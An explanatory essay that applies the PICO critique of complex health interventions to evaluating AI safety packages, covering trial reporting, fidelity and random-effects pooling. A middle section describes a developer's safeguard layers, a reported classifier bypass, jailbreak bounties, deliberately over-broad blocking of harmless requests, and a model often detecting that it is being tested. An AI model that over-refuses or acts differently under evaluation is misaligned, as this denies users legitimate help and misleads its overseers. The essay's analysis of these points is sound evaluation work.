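# Evaluating AI safety packages with many components: the PICO critique, and how results should be specified and pooled

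## What are PICO, complex interventions and AI safety packages?

PICO is a four-part template for asking whether a treatment or programme works. The letters stand for population (who receives the programme), intervention (what it consists of), comparator (what researchers compare it with) and outcome (what they measure afterwards). Health researchers use the template to plan trials and to decide which trials belong together in a summary. It works well for a pill. The PICO critique is that it works less well for a programme with many parts, because a few words under "intervention" can leave out most of what the staff did, and an average across programmes that share little more than a name may describe none of them.

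An AI safety package is the set of safety measures that act together on one deployed AI system. Companies now release their models with such packages. A developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters, monitors for abuse and sets rules about who may use the model. A single score for a package could mislead in the same way as a single score for a health programme.

### A health programme as a PICO question

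In discharge planning, staff assess what health and social care a patient will need after leaving hospital and draw up an individual plan for the move. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes summaries of health research, reviewed the evidence on it in *Discharge planning from hospital* (2022). The review's full PICO question is whether, for people in hospital (population), a discharge plan tailored to the individual (intervention), compared with routine discharge (comparator), changes the length of the stay, readmissions, health, satisfaction and costs (outcomes).

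The evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the intervention and who gets the comparator. The two groups should therefore differ only in the care they receive, so a later difference in outcomes is probably due to that care. *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address* (Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, defines an intervention's effect as this contrast between groups. The effect can therefore change if the comparator changes, even if the intervention stays the same.

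A systematic review gathers every trial it can find that meets criteria fixed in advance. The review of discharge planning found 33 trials, with 12,242 participants. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into a pooled estimate, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. Among patients with a medical condition, the pooled risk ratio for readmission across 17 trials was 0.89, meaning that the risk over roughly three months was about 11% lower with a discharge plan than without one. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty due to chance, ran from 0.81 to 0.97. Across 11 trials, the first hospital stay was on average about three quarters of a day shorter with a plan. Deaths hardly differed, and the effect on costs remained unclear. The benefit is small and probably real, but we can't tell from the pooled estimate which sort of plan produced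 it.

Shepperd, Lewin and colleagues (2009) had already raised this difficulty in *Can We Systematically Review Studies That Evaluate Complex Interventions?* They pointed to case management, a related kind of programme that coordinates one patient's care across several services and has no agreed typology. The label covers a brokerage model, an integrated care pathway, a liaison service and self-managed care, and a given programme may combine several of these. In one meta-analysis of discharge planning with follow-up support, the programmes also varied, from a single home visit to extended care at home.

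Trials of an identical programme would still give somewhat different results, because each trial has different patients. Heterogeneity is variation beyond that, in the true effects. Shepperd and colleagues give an example from tuberculosis treatment, where "directly observed therapy" means somebody watches the patient take the drugs. Across all trials, observation did no better than letting patients take the drugs unobserved (risk ratio 1.02, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.21). When the reviewers grouped the trials by place, observation at home showed a small benefit (1.10, from 1.02 to 1.18). One possible reason is that travelling to a clinic five days a week is a burden. A subgroup result like this is weaker evidence than a trial designed to compare home and clinic observation. Still, a health ministry that read only the overall figure might have dropped home observation without seeing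 the evidence that it helps.

Part of the confusion comes from using PICO for several purposes. Thomas and colleagues note that reviewers write a broad PICO to decide which trials to include, and a narrower one for each average they plan to calculate. Each trial also has a PICO, which describes what its researchers investigated. With complex programmes, most problems arise because the PICO of an average differs from the PICOs of the trials it combines.

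### Where complexity comes from

A complex intervention is a programme whose effect depends on several components, on how they interact, or on the setting. *Intervention complexity* (Thomas, Petticrew and colleagues, 2024), chapter 17 of the Cochrane handbook, treats complexity as a matter of degree, with several sources, and draws no line between simple and complex interventions. Even a single drug looks complicated when one considers whether patients keep taking it.

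The most obvious source of complexity is the number of components. If a programme with five parts works, the overall result can't show which part was responsible. Analysts often assume that the effects of the parts add up, and Thomas and colleagues accept that the effects often do. But parts can also strengthen or weaken each other, and one component may have no effect until another reaches a certain dose.

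Counting an intervention's components takes judgement. Guise, Chang and Viswanathan (2014) interviewed 15 experts for *Systematic Reviews of Complex Multicomponent Health Care Interventions*, a report for a US government health research agency, and found no shared vocabulary. Some would treat seminars, brochures and websites as one component, education, while others would count anything separable that plausibly has its own effect. One expert distinguished fixed components, which always occur together and which a reviewer can treat as a bundle, from variable components, which are the norm and occur in only some versions of a programme.

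The UK Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds health research, has published guidance on such programmes since 2000. *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) replaced the earlier guidance. Its list of what makes a programme complex also includes components, but much of it concerns people: the range of behaviours a programme tries to change, the skills it demands of those who deliver and receive it, and the freedom local staff have to vary it. Its example is a programme in Glasgow whose link workers put general practice patients in touch with community resources. The programme could differ from one practice to the next, and it dealt with bereavement, substance use, employment and learning difficulties, which makes it hard even to choose an outcome to measure.

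Context means the circumstances in which people develop, deliver and evaluate a programme. Skivington and colleagues cite a policy of setting up breastfeeding groups, after which breastfeeding rates rose in some localities and fell in others. The evaluators traced part of the difference to factors such as staff morale and suitable premises. People can also respond to a programme in ways that weaken its effect. When a government banned multi-buy discounts on alcohol, retailers reduced the ban's effect by cutting the price of single items to what they would have cost in a multi-buy offer.

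If a programme is allowed to vary, someone has to decide what counts as the same programme. Thomas and colleagues describe a trial of community education to prevent depression. The evaluators could hold the form constant by giving every patient the same leaflet, or hold the function constant by helping each site communicate in a way that suits local language and literacy. Both approaches are defensible, and the word "education" in a PICO entry would cover either.

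The MRC framework calls for a programme theory, an account of how a programme should produce its effects and under what conditions. Skivington and colleagues report that researchers who analysed documents from the English health service's diabetes prevention programme found no explicit theory, so it was unclear why particular components were included. The framework also allows for a stronger view, that effects depend so heavily on context that an average is of little use to decision makers elsewhere. It doesn't adopt this view in every case, and it still treats a randomised trial as the best design for some questions.

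### Inside one AI safety package

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published enough about its safeguards for an outsider to identify the components of a safety package. In June 2026 it released one large language model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document for the release, the two share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) but differ in their safeguards.

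Fable 5's package builds on one that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, under the name AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company set out the earlier package in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and assessed it in *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Put together, the documents from both years give roughly this anatomy:

| Where it acts | Components | What they do |
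|---|---|---|
| In training | Harmlessness training | Teaches the model to refuse requests for help in causing harm |
| On the input | System prompt; real-time classifiers | Gives the model standing instructions; checks requests for signs of misuse |
| On the output | Real-time classifiers; fallback | Stops a harmful answer; in some interfaces, passes the request to a less capable model |
| On the account | Usage policy; vetting and exemptions | Bans certain uses; lets approved organisations work with fewer restrictions |
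| After the event | Offline monitoring; data retention; bug bounty; threat intelligence; rapid response | Finds misuse and weaknesses that got past the other layers, and repairs them |

Harmlessness training changes the model's weights, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both have it. The system prompt is text that a provider puts before every conversation, and it can apply to only one product. In tests, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. Outside developers who access the model another way don't automatically get that fix.

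The classifiers are separate AI models that read requests and answers during the conversation. To build the ASL-3 versions, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and permissible uses that come close to the dangerous material. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons. Fable 5 added much broader ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with classifiers for work on frontier AI development and for "distillation", the large-scale copying of a model's abilities into a competing model.

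Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of all sessions. Calculating the rate of false refusals would instead require knowing how many requests were harmless and how many of those the classifiers stopped.

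When a classifier triggers, the response depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In the programming interface for outside developers, the request is blocked by default and a reason is given, but developers can opt in to the fallback. Anthropic ran its cyberattack evaluations with blocking switched on and no attempt to evade the safeguards, and Fable 5 made no progress on them. With fallback, Anthropic reports, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is producing the answers. The weights and classifiers are the same in both cases, but the two results lead to very different estimates of how much help an attacker could get.

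Some accounts get a different package. Under ASL-3, Anthropic exempts organisations from particular classifiers after checking their legitimacy, their security and their record of following its rules. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic also planned a programme to give selected life scientists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. The same weights would then be deployed with at least three different packages.

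The remaining components work after a conversation has ended. Offline monitors can be more accurate than the real-time classifiers because nobody is waiting for an answer, but they can't stop a response as it is being generated. For models of this class, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. The ASL-3 bug bounty paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards across a field of harmful questions. Contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation. Once Anthropic learns of a weakness, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, while deeper redesigns take weeks or months.

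These repairs change the package but not its name. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. By the end of that month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported a bypass. It stopped that bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August the company revised the biology safeguards, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own testing. False-refusal rates from early June and late August would both be labelled "Fable 5" but would describe different interventions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model again presents a single model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards.

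Evidence can also come from a package that was never deployed. The large public challenge in the ASL-3 safeguards report tested earlier classifiers, which Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers it deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic warns that the deployed system may be less robust than the test results imply.

A PICO question for the Fable 5 package is easy to write: among people who send requests to the model, do the safeguards, compared with the same model without them, reduce the harmful help people obtain, and how many harmless requests do they stop? The comparator is the hardest part to specify. A comparison with Mythos 5, which seems the natural choice because it has the same weights, would measure only the effect of the package's outer layers, because both models have the same harmlessness training. It is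 also unclear which version of Mythos 5 to use. The version that partners use has its safeguards lifted "in some areas", according to Anthropic's launch announcement, whereas the system card describes the version in its tests as being without safeguards. For many of its biological and chemical tests, Anthropic used another version, a "helpful-only" model from which it had removed the harmlessness safeguards. The package would probably look more effective against that comparator, because the comparison would also include the effect of the training.

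The sources of complexity from health research all have counterparts in AI safety packages. Components interact, since a classifier adds nothing on requests that the model would have refused anyway. The interface is part of the context. Behaviour matters too, since Anthropic expects attackers to adapt to its classifiers and expects to adapt in turn, much as the retailers did with their discounts. But a developer can run identical weights thousands of times with one component on and then off, which a hospital cannot do with a component such as a nurse. Some of the people on the receiving end of a safety package also work hard to defeat it, which discharge planners don't usually face.

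### Who has treated AI as a complex intervention

Aliya Amirova, who publishes research in healthcare, psychology and epidemiology, proposed in a forum post that developers should treat AI systems as complex interventions and follow the MRC framework. Each system would have a programme theory. Developers would consult the people it affects, keep monitoring it after release and refine it based on what they found. Amirova also recommended randomised trials, meta-analysis and reporting standards modelled on those in medicine.

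Forum readers were unenthusiastic about the idea. One objected that it concerns today's AI, which works as a tool and has no real goals, while forum members worry mainly about future systems that do. Another thought public health a reasonable source of ideas but expected humans to stay in control for only a short time. Amirova replied that nobody can work out the risks of advanced AI by abstract reasoning alone, and that an AI acting in the world is a complex intervention whose uncertainties researchers can estimate by experiment.

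The objection limits the proposal but does not defeat it, because developers deploy safety packages on today's models and somebody has to find out whether they work. The analogy with drugs is weak in one respect, since a system with goals might behave differently because it is in a trial. Current models already make testing harder. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, meaning that the model often detects that it is in a test, sometimes without mentioning it.

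In *Evaluating AI in Social Programs*, a paper from University College Cork, Loy and Bantry-White (2026) also start from the MRC framework and apply it to AI in social services. They consider it promising but think it doesn't adequately cover how AI systems and the people who work with them shape each other. They therefore add six dimensions: anticipatory design, ethics, continuous evaluation of impact, participatory design, attention to how AI alters professional roles, and a wider idea of adherence that includes adaptation and resistance. They call the result a "socio-technical intervention". The paper is conceptual and leaves practical methods to future work. Of the six additions, continuous evaluation probably matters most for safety packages, given how often Fable 5's safeguards changed in one summer.

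For both Amirova and the Cork researchers, the intervention is the AI system, used by a social worker or a member of the public. In a study of a safety package, the intervention is the set of safeguards, and the model's role is closer to the patient's. Neither proposal addresses PICO descriptions that give too little detail or the problem of averaging results across dissimilar deployments. No established literature explicitly applies the PICO critique to AI safety packages. The health literature documents the problems of complex programmes, and developers' documents show safety packages with similar features, but it is an inference that these packages have the same problems.

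## What does a four-part PICO description leave out?

The half of the PICO critique that concerns reporting also matters for pooling, because researchers can't sensibly average the results of programmes without knowing what those programmes involved. In 2009, Shepperd and colleagues wrote that the need for better descriptions was becoming urgent, and newer surveys suggest that researchers have been slow to improve them.

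### One label, many programmes

A review might describe a comparison as "case management, compared with usual care". That description would fit a trial of a brokerage model, in which the case manager mostly arranges services that other people provide, or a trial of self-managed care, in which the patient does much of the coordinating. A hospital manager who read that case management works therefore wouldn't know what kind of staff to hire.

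Case management also falls under a vaguer label, "continuity of care", along with shared care, telephone follow-up and patient-held records. A search for one of these terms can miss trials of the others. Reviewers must then judge which of the trials they found belong in the review. Shepperd and colleagues cite a review of patient-centred care in which the reviewers had trouble agreeing on what counted as patient-centred. Two teams could start from the same PICO question and end up with different trials.

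Desveaux, McBrien and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping variation in intervention design*, analysed 19 programmes in which a "patient navigator" helps people with chronic illnesses to get care and keep to their treatment. Their definition of a navigator excluded clinical case managers, yet in four of the publications the navigators were called "case managers". They counted 17 different activities, including arranging transport, helping with insurance claims and giving emotional support. They recorded 148 instances of these activities across the programmes, and learned of 38 of them only by asking the original researchers.

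### What goes missing under each letter

The population entry normally states who could take part, but it is often harder to find out who did. In *Reporting Quality of Social and Psychological Intervention Trials*, only 33% of trial reports gave the number of eligible people and 31% the number who received treatment. Reviews leave out even more. *Applicability and generalisability of the results of systematic reviews* examined 98 reviews on tobacco use and HIV, of which 47 consistently recorded participants' ages, one their socioeconomic status and none their other illnesses. Such details can determine whether a programme works. In a reply to Shepperd and colleagues, Geoff Wong observed that what smokers can do to quit depends on their personal circumstances, including their health.

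The "intervention" part of a PICO description names a treatment without listing its components and doses. *Is the study treatment replicable by clinicians?*, a set of conference slides by Glasziou, Meats and colleagues, gives the example of a trial of salt reduction for high blood pressure. The published description mentioned individual and weekly group counselling, followed by less intensive support. The other details were in an earlier paper that it cited. Patients had one individual session, then ten weekly 90-minute group sessions with a nutritionist, and some further sessions later. They tasted foods, discussed articles and kept diaries at least six days a week, and staff measured the sodium in their urine. A doctor who handed out a leaflet about salt would be offering a different treatment, but a PICO description could give both the same name.

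The dose patients receive can differ from the dose they were offered. All 100 trial reports in *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* gave the number of people randomised, but only 58 gave the number who started their allocated treatment.

The comparator is usually the least detailed part of a PICO description. Usual care is a treatment too, and *Methodological limitations of psychosocial interventions in patients with an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD)* points out that the more intense it is, the smaller the measured difference between the groups. Suppose 15% of patients return to hospital under a new discharge programme. At a hospital where 20% return under usual care, the programme appears to prevent five readmissions per hundred patients. At another hospital, where usual care already includes a follow-up call and 16% return, the same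 programme would appear to prevent one.

In *Selection and reporting of usual care comparators when designing primary care trials*, Dawson, Turner and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers had described usual care comparators in 83 protocols. They rated 72% of the descriptions as basic, meaning that they gave at most a reference to a guideline or a plain list of treatments, with nothing on who gave the treatments or how often. Four protocols contained only the words "usual care", and one acknowledged that usual care varied between sites. Reporting was even poorer in the 67 trials of exercise for knee osteoarthritis that da Silva Neto, Caldas and colleagues (2026) scored on a 12-item checklist in *Reporting Completeness of Usual Care Comparator Groups in Exercise‐Based Trials*. The median score for usual care was 1. Every comparator earned a point for having a name, so in at least half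 of the trials researchers had adequately reported only the name.

A research team can restrict usual care to a fixed protocol, which makes the contrast between groups clearer, or leave it open, which makes the trial more like ordinary practice. *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* treats this as a trade-off that depends on the purpose of the trial. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the researchers made and what the control group received.

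An outcome entry such as "medication errors" leaves out which errors were counted and when. Sutcliffe, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, reviewed 20 trials of electronic prescribing for children, in which clinicians order drugs by computer instead of on paper. One trial tested whether nurses noticed wrongly programmed infusion pumps, which is a different outcome from whether doctors prescribe the wrong dose. Two others counted errors both right after the system's launch and later, and both found greater benefits at the later date, so the early counts alone would have made the systems look less effective.

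Trials also differ in how directly their outcomes measure patients' health. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* covers 103 trials of diagnostic tests. In 38 of them, the primary outcomes were steps in the process of care, such as treatment decisions. Six of the 103 did not clearly specify a primary outcome.

### Whether staff delivered the programme as designed

Even a full description of the plan can mislead if the staff did something else. Fidelity is the degree to which they delivered the programme as its designers intended. Without a record of fidelity, readers can't tell whether a disappointing result means that the programme doesn't work or that staff didn't deliver it properly. Shepperd and colleagues wanted reviews to assess which had happened.

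*Intervention description is not enough*, a study of seven trials of complex interventions, shows how much the treatment delivered can differ from the one planned. Several programmes called for a set number of sessions with a practitioner, but the number, nature and length of the sessions patients received varied a great deal. The trial researchers hadn't specified beforehand how much variation they would accept. In one trial, an independent assessor listened to recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy and thought the sessions were acceptable under one model of the therapy but not under his own. In another, the lead investigator admitted that the two treatments being compared might be less distinct than intended.

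*Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials* checked how well trials on acid reflux and hiatus hernia complied with the 2010 version of CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials. Of the 35 trials that didn't test drugs, 33 met the item on describing the interventions in enough detail for others to repeat them. Only three gave details of how the researchers had assessed or encouraged care providers' adherence to the protocol. Shepperd and colleagues had made a similar complaint, that researchers can follow the guidelines without giving adequate details of the intervention.

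*CONSORT 2025 statement* replaces the 2010 version with a 30-item checklist. Its companion, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, covers pragmatic trials, which test a treatment under ordinary clinical conditions and leave staff a lot of freedom. Researchers running such a trial shouldn't try to enforce fidelity, but they should at least record the most important components of what patients received. For instance, in a surgical trial that leaves the procedure to the surgeon, they should record the surgical approach, the anaesthesia, and the care before and after the operation.

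A departure from the plan isn't always a failure. In a second reply to Shepperd and colleagues, Aziz Sheikh gave the example of the UK's National Programme for Information Technology, a huge project that changed its name, changed leadership several times and kept adding core deliverables. Sheikh argued that researchers should record such changes and the reasons for them rather than treat them as lapses in fidelity. Anthropic's repairs to the Fable 5 safeguards are a similar case, because judging the August version by its fidelity to the June design would count the improvements as failures.

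### Same function, different form

When a programme varies from place to place, evaluators can still hold either its form or its function constant. Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004), in *Complex interventions*, argued for keeping the function constant. They disagreed with the Medical Research Council, which then wanted trials to standardise a programme's content and delivery as far as possible. They also disagreed with some health promotion researchers, who accepted that trials required this but thought programmes had to adapt to local conditions, and so abandoned trials.

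Hawe and colleagues rejected the assumption that both camps shared. They argued that a workshop for general practitioners is a way to involve doctors in changing their organisation or to teach them a skill, and that a site that can achieve the same thing differently is still running the programme. Fidelity then means fit with the theory of how change should happen. In support, they cited a meta-analysis of 500 trials of patient education, in which programmes were more likely to work if they had features such as tailoring to the patient's learning needs or feedback on progress. These features describe what the teaching does for the patient, whatever the medium. They also asked whether too much standardisation might explain the weak effects of several expensive community trials, but did not test this.

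Defining a component by its function keeps programmes comparable when the function is specific enough for an observer to tell if it is missing. *Improving Comparative Effectiveness Research of Complex Health Interventions*, which sets out standards from a US research institute, gives the example of a diabetes programme whose function is to ensure that patients and clinicians communicate about blood glucose readings taken at home. One clinic might use an app for this and another a paper diary. An auditor could check how many readings reached a clinician at each clinic, and if nearly all of them did at both, the two could reasonably be compared as versions of one programme.

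Describing a component by its function can hide differences when the function is broad. "Coordinating care" fits every form of case management, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Electronic prescribing is a harder test because its theory was well established. The computer supports the clinician's decision at the moment of prescribing and makes the order legible and complete. That function could describe all 20 systems in the review by Sutcliffe and colleagues. Yet the trial reports repeatedly stressed a matter of form, namely whether anyone had adapted the system for children, whose doses depend on age and weight. Two of the three trials with harmful results used systems that had not been adapted for children.

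Hawe and colleagues could answer that the theory had stated the function badly, and that "suggest a dose suited to this child" would have distinguished the systems. That is fair, but it is much easier to see after the results are in. If researchers may redefine the function whenever a trial goes wrong, no result can count against their theory, so they need to specify the function and a way of checking it before the trial begins. Hawe and colleagues themselves warned against using talk of complex systems as an excuse for "anything goes".

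A description by function also has to cover the comparator. *Exposing the key functions of a complex intervention for shared care* draws on a trial in which general practices and mental health services shared patients' care. It separates functions that only the programme supplies from general functions of a service, such as regular patient reviews, which control sites may also develop in response to local or national policy. If they did, a reader who knew only the programme's functions would overestimate how much the two groups differed.

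People who want to copy a programme also need to know its form, because that is what they have to buy, staff and schedule. The US standards call for a description of both function and form, which seems right. The description of an AI safety package would need both too. Refusal training and an output filter both serve to prevent harmful answers, so a tester who knew only that function could not tell which one was running.

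### How often trial reports are good enough

In *What is missing from descriptions of treatment in trials and reviews?*, Glasziou, Meats and colleagues (2008) asked two practising clinicians about each of 80 consecutive studies, to find out whether they could use the treatment with a patient the next day. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* reports that the descriptions were inadequate in 41 of the 80 original articles. Descriptions were adequate for 67% of drug treatments and 29% of other treatments. A journal had selected these studies for clinicians from a very large pool, based on their validity and relevance, so the average trial report may well be worse.

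The researchers could fix about half of the inadequate descriptions by checking references, searching the internet or writing to the authors. Some of the replies didn't help. One team had given heart failure patients a booklet that existed only in Spanish and had used software that was not publicly available. A meta-analysis on insomnia had concluded that "behavioural interventions" work. When asked which regimen they would recommend, its authors replied that several kinds of therapy led to similar improvements and pointed to their reference list.

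*Poor description of non-pharmacological interventions* (Hoffmann, Erueti and Glasziou, 2013) used a stricter method. It covered every trial of a non-drug treatment published in six leading medical journals in 2009, which came to 133 trials with 137 interventions. Two raters scored each description on a checklist, and a description counted as complete only if it passed every item. At first, 53 of the 137 passed (39%), and after the researchers wrote to the trial authors, 81 did (59%). The most common gap was in materials such as leaflets and training manuals, which were complete for 47% of interventions at first and 92% after the trial authors replied. Some trial authors cited copyright, and one could not find "my old computer files", at most four years after publication.

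Complexity doesn't explain all of the missing detail. Hoffmann and colleagues mention an analysis of 262 trials of cancer chemotherapy in which only 11% gave complete details of the treatment, and 16% left out even how patients received the drug.

Later figures vary, partly because raters apply different standards. For the knee trials, da Silva Neto and colleagues gave no credit for partial reporting, and the exercise programmes had a median score of 4 out of 12. *Effectiveness, acceptability, and completeness of intervention reporting of psychological interventions*, a 2026 review on dementia and mild cognitive impairment, gave half marks for partial reporting and found a mean of 64%. In *A sex- and gender-based analysis of alcohol treatment intervention research involving youth*, 56% of articles had all the relevant details on eight of 12 items, but only four articles had them on all 12.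 These figures can't show a trend, but *Description of complex interventions* looked for one in trials since 2002 and found no improvement. Other studies show that researchers have become better at reporting methods such as randomisation.

### Four attempts at a repair

Most of these newer scores are based on the TIDieR checklist. Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues (2014) published it in *Better reporting of interventions* as a template for describing a treatment so that others can repeat it. The first eight of its 12 items cover the treatment's brief name, the reasons for it, the materials, the procedures, who provided it, how, where, and when and how much. The last four cover tailoring, modifications, planned fidelity and actual fidelity. A reader of a completed checklist for case management would know what training the case managers had, what they did for patients and how often they saw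 them.

TIDieR covers nearly everything that a PICO entry omits, but there is little sign that it has changed practice. In the knee trials, the median score for exercise was 4 both before and after 2014, and the median for usual care stayed at 1. Planned fidelity appeared in 3% of the exercise descriptions and actual fidelity in 1.5%. These trials cover only one field, and the comparison doesn't show which authors had used the checklist. Dawson and colleagues examined stated use of several kinds of guidelines, mostly ones other than TIDieR. Of the 60 protocols with a basic description of usual care, 38 came from authors who said they had followed a guideline. The year before TIDieR came out, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that a checklist would probably not be enough unless editors and reviewers enforced it.

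Some tools let reviewers work with existing trial reports instead of waiting for better ones. The intervention Complexity Assessment Tool for Systematic Reviews (iCAT_SR) lets them rate each programme on six core dimensions: whom it targets, which behaviours it aims to change, its active components, how much tailoring it allows, the skills needed to deliver it, and the skills needed to receive it. Four optional dimensions cover interaction between components, dependence on the setting, dependence on the individuals involved, and the causal path from programme to outcome.

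In *Application of the intervention Complexity Assessment Tool for Systematic Reviews*, Cadogan, Rankin and colleagues (2020) tried the tool on 20 studies of programmes to improve prescribing for older people who take several medicines. The two raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). But all 20 programmes got the same rating on three of the six core dimensions, so those three did not distinguish between them. The researchers could not use the optional dimensions for lack of information, even after emailing the studies' authors. None of the 20 reports contained any information on how the components interacted.

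Intervention component analysis is a more inventive way around poor reporting. Sutcliffe and colleagues developed it for their review of electronic prescribing, after the accepted theory had failed to explain why results differed so much. One team sorted the trials by outcome. Another coded every line of the intervention descriptions, though one article gave only the intervention's name, and collected what the trialists had written about their experience in the discussion sections. The reviewers then compared the features of the successful and unsuccessful systems. In fifteen reports, trialists praised tools that clinicians actively use, such as dose calculators, while in four they praised automatic features such as alerts. In fourteen reports, they recommended adapting the system for children or warned against using a generic one.

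Sutcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that the method generates hypotheses but doesn't test them. If an article doesn't mention a feature, the system may have lacked it or the authors may not have reported it. Authors may also be wrong about what caused a bad result. One trial found a significant rise in deaths after a hospital introduced an unadapted system, but the hospital had also prepared for only three months, trained its staff poorly and had problems with its infrastructure. Two other trials used systems not designed for children, and neither trial was among the three with harmful results.

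The remaining repair would change PICO itself by having reviewers specify a narrower PICO for each synthesis as well as the broad one for the review. *The use of 'PICO for synthesis' and methods for synthesis without meta-analysis* (Cumpston and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review of psychosocial programmes to help pregnant women stop smoking. Any such programme was eligible for the review, but the first synthesis only compared counselling with usual care, with abstinence in late pregnancy as the outcome. Another analysis combined all the programmes to find out whether they help in general, with subgroups for single-component, multi-component and tailored programmes.

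*Development of the InSynQ checklist* presents an 11-item tool for planning and reporting these narrower questions. Its developers found that existing guidelines did not distinguish between the two kinds of PICO. More than 30 people gave feedback on the draft, and all 12 who answered a survey said it would help them. These responses show some demand for the tool, but they don't show that using it improves reviews.

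### Was PICO meant to describe a programme?

Most of the evidence above is about trial reports, and a defender of PICO can fairly object that it was never meant to replace them. Reviewers use it to frame a question and decide which studies to look for. In the Cochrane review that Cadogan and colleagues worked from, the intervention entry covered any programme that aimed to improve prescribing for older people on several medicines, provided the researchers assessed prescribing with a validated tool. The comparator was usual care "as defined by the study". These criteria are sensible for a search, because narrower ones would have excluded relevant trials before anyone read them.

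The defence works against the charge that PICO entries are too short. It works less well when a broad entry also serves as the description of what the reviewers found, because the details must then come from elsewhere. "As defined by the study" relies on each trial's researchers to describe usual care, and most of the protocols that Dawson and colleagues read gave only a basic description. A separate PICO for each synthesis also depends on the trial reports, because reviewers can analyse counselling apart from financial incentives only if the reports make clear which women received which.

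Sutcliffe and colleagues, who carry out reviews for the English health department, report that policymakers often begin with an outcome, such as healthier eating, and want to know which approaches might improve it, for whom and in what situation. They are less interested in a single pooled estimate. A PICO entry helps them find the evidence, but the useful part is the programme description it should lead to.

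## When does pooling dissimilar programmes mislead?

Reviewers who know what each programme involved must still decide whether to average the results. The standard tool for averaging results from programmes that differ is the random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies. It estimates both the average effect and how much the true effects vary. Reviewers often quote only the average, which causes much of the trouble with pooling.

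### The random-effects model

Suppose researchers have run k trials. The effect y they observe in trial i differs by chance from the true effect in that trial, and the standard error s shows how large that difference is likely to be. A fixed-effect model assumes that the true effect is the same in every trial, so the observed effects differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true effects have a mean μ and a variance τ² (tau squared), and usually that they follow a normal distribution. Their standard deviation is τ. For risk ratios, analysts work with the logarithms, so that halving and doubling the risk are equally far from no effect.

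The analyst first estimates τ² from how much more the results scatter than chance would explain. Each trial then gets the weight 1/(s² + τ²), instead of the 1/s² used in the fixed-effect model, and the pooled estimate is the weighted average of the observed effects. Adding the same τ² to every trial's variance makes the weights more equal, so small trials count for more. In a Cochrane training example with five trials of inpatient rehabilitation, the most precise trial has 39% of the weight under the fixed-effect model and 34% under the random-effects model, while the least precise goes from 9% to 11%. This is a drawback if small trials tend to exaggerate effects, because their results then have more influence on the pooled estimate.

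In an invented example, ten equally precise trials of a discharge programme give a mean log risk ratio of −0.20, with a standard error (SE) of 0.09 and a τ of 0.25. This converts to a pooled risk ratio of 0.82, an 18% reduction in readmissions. The 95% confidence interval is −0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.09, which corresponds to risk ratios from about 0.69 to 0.98. So the programme probably reduces readmissions on average.

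A hospital that is thinking of adopting the programme wants to know something else, namely what the effect would be there. For that it needs the prediction interval:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ is the estimated mean. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution to allow for the uncertainty in estimating τ from a limited number of trials. With k − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom, t is 2.31, and the interval is −0.20 ± 0.61, or risk ratios from about 0.44 to 1.51. (The current version of Cochrane's handbook uses k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives 0.45 to 1.49.) The programme might therefore more than halve readmissions in the new hospital or raise them by half.

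Both intervals are correct, because the first is about the mean and the second is about one more member of the group. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* makes the point with exam marks. If a class averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, most students score between 10 and 90, and knowing the class average more precisely wouldn't help anyone guess the mark of a particular student. More trials have the same limited use here. If there were 100 trials in the invented example instead of ten, the confidence interval would shrink a lot and the prediction interval only a little:

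| Number of trials | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 to 0.98 | 0.44 to 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 0.87 | 0.50 to 1.35 |

A programme can still be useful when its prediction interval includes 1. Without further information, the hospital's best single guess is still 0.82. If the estimates of μ and τ are accurate, the programme would increase readmissions at roughly one site in five. The hospital should next find out what those sites have in common.

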